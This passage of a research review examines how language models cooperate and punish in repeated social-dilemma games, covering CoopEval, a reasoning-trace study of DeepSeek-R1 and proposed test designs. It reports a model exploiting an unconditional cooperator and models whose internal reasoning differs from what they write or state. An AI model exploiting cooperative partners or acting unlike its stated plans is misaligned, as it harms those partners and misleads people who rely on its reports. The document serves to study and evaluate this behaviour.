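*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in repeated games where players could punish only by withdrawing cooperation. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025. No experiment in this section included a model released in 2026, so the results may not describe current agents.

CoopEval uses four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price claims. It compares several ways to support cooperation:

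- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose their moves under a published plan.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

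A score of 0 means players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows scores after a 1,000-step simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no support | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
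| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts bind the players, so nobody has to decide whether to carry out a threat, while repetition relies on the agents' own responses. Repetition's high score after selection suggests that the models that became common did not let defectors exploit them for long. But a population that cooperates almost all the time gives little evidence of how its members would respond to a new defection.

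Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these approaches can support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but for repetition and reputation the proof requires a complete history. For the shortened histories used in the experiments, the paper proves only that there is a Nash equilibrium, which may rely on a threat that isn't credible. The same limitation applies to the version of reputation that shows only the partner's own record.

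Players can solve this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if both defect whenever any of the last three rounds contains a defection, and otherwise cooperate. Once either has defected, both keep defecting, so the visible history always contains a defection and the plan works like grim trigger. With CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are the same as in Slantchev's example, the plan is subgame-perfect when δ ≥ 1/2. CoopEval's δ is 0.8.

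With these payoffs, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay-lose-shift is subgame-perfect at 0.8. An agent could therefore score highly in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma with a strategy whose threats are not credible.

Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation under repetition hardly changed. All the values they tried are above 1/2, the threshold for sustaining cooperation, so this result does not show that the models ignore the future. A test at δ = 0.3, where no threat can sustain cooperation, would be more informative.

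In the reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so some of the apparent punishment may be ordinary defection.

CoopEval makes earlier conclusions about reasoning look less general. In its single-round games, modern conventional models defected as consistently as reasoning models did. But its prompts told every model to maximize its own points, whereas Li and Shirado gave no goal. CoopEval also asked GPT-4o, which played in both studies, to reason before it answered. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods trials but only about 20% of the time in CoopEval, although each contributed point returned half a point to every player in both games. Differences in the prompts, and not only differences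 between models, therefore probably account for much of the change since 2025.

### Mistaking a conditional cooperator for a defector

An agent may keep defecting to punish its opponent, or because it has misunderstood that opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examined this by having a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model played 50 games against each of five scripted opponents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that moved at random, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player.

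Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a good chance of another round. It did not name the game or describe the opponent. The model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds.

The researchers split the model's written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model which kind of opponent it faced and what move it would make next, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. The probabilities for the kind of opponent tended to change before those for the model's next move.

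After recognising the unconditional cooperator, the model exploited it. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. This suggests that its cooperation depended at least partly on how it expected the opponent to respond.

The model did worse against tit-for-tat. In almost half of the rounds, it ended with the wrong belief about its opponent, and in 94.6% of those, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the tit-for-tat player for one that always defects, and so kept defecting. It also became more confident over the course of a game, whether or not it was right.

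Ten rounds of mutual defection do not show whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional defection. Only a tit-for-tat player would return to cooperation if the model cooperated, but the model should still be willing to test for one. On the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9, cooperating once loses 13 points if the opponent keeps defecting. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating from then on earns 372 points, compared with 250 from defecting forever. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is at least 13/135, or about 10%.

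Das and Dube measured the model's beliefs as well as its moves, so they could trace much of its behaviour against tit-for-tat to a mistake about the opponent. From the moves alone, they might have described that behaviour as excessive punishment. But their game has no separate punishment action, so the results reveal little about the model's willingness to give up some of its own payoff to punish. An experimenter studying that willingness can avoid errors about the opponent by telling the model which strategy the opponent follows, as Duffy and colleagues did with people.

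### Repairing the tests

Of these studies, only Liu and colleagues' design reliably identifies punishment that loses points, but it can't show whether the same models would also punish when doing so gains points. Teo's contribution game could test for both kinds of punishment with some changes, starting with a scripted member that contributes nothing, so that every group has somebody to punish.

The experimenter should vary the price of punishment, using the same range of prices in a single round with strangers and in a repeated game. Only the difference in punishment between the two can reflect the prospect of later benefits. An agent that punishes less at higher prices is not necessarily calculating future gains, since people in Liu and colleagues' experiment also punished less as the price rose, although they could never recover the cost.

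The repeated game also needs a suitable continuation probability, δ. At δ = 0.3, a self-interested player should stop punishing once it costs more than about 5 tokens, a limit that is easy to test. At Teo's δ of 0.8, the limit would be 12 × 0.8/0.2 = 48 tokens, more than anyone earns in a round. Both limits assume that the group can see who punished. In Teo's version the group could not see this, so the prompt would have to reveal it.

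If the experimenter announces the last round and an agent still spends points to punish in it, the agent may want to punish even when no rounds follow, or it may have overlooked the announcement, as Teo's 32-billion-parameter model seems to have done. The experimenter can check which is true by asking the agent whether another round will follow, and by making the same announcement in a game without a punishment stage. An agent that stops contributing in the last round of that game, but still punishes in the last round of the game with punishment, has understood the announcement and is willing to lose points to punish.

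Neutral labels such as "Option A" reduce the influence of words like "punish". Using several sets of labels is better still, because it shows how much the results vary with the wording. When changing a label has twice the effect of adding a punishment stage, as with Teo's 14-billion-parameter model, the experimenter has not measured the effect of punishment precisely enough to interpret it.

Renaming a famous game may not be enough to disguise it. The models tested in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. The experimenter can check whether a model is relying on a memorized answer by changing the payoffs or δ so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, a model that recommends tit-for-tat in every repeated prisoner's dilemma will be wrong with CoopEval's payoffs and δ = 0.3,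 where the best response to a tit-for-tat player is to always defect.

Tests should compare a model's stated plans with its play. Li and Shirado asked models for the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game. The average answer was 10 points out of 100 for GPT-4o, 7 for o1 and 22 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not then make lower offers to see whether the models would reject them as they had said they would.

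Teo also asked models how much they would contribute if the others contributed a given amount. The 32-billion-parameter model's stated contribution rose by about half a token for each extra token from the others, much as people's do. During the game, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, while people's fell. Teo takes this as a sign that the models have a sensible response but don't update it as they play. This evidence isn't conclusive, because players who match one another will keep contributing if nobody starts to contribute less.

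A better comparison would ask the model what it would do in the exact situation the experimenter plans to create, such as when a member contributes nothing in the last round. One set of copies of the model should state this plan and another should play, because answering a question can change a model's next decision, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Written reasoning can't replace this comparison, since Das and Dube found signs of ideas such as exploitation and punishment in a model's internal activity even when it had not written them down.

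Some copies of an agent state a plan, and other copies play the game. If the first group promises to punish a free-rider in the last round but the copies that play do not punish, the stated threat is not credible.
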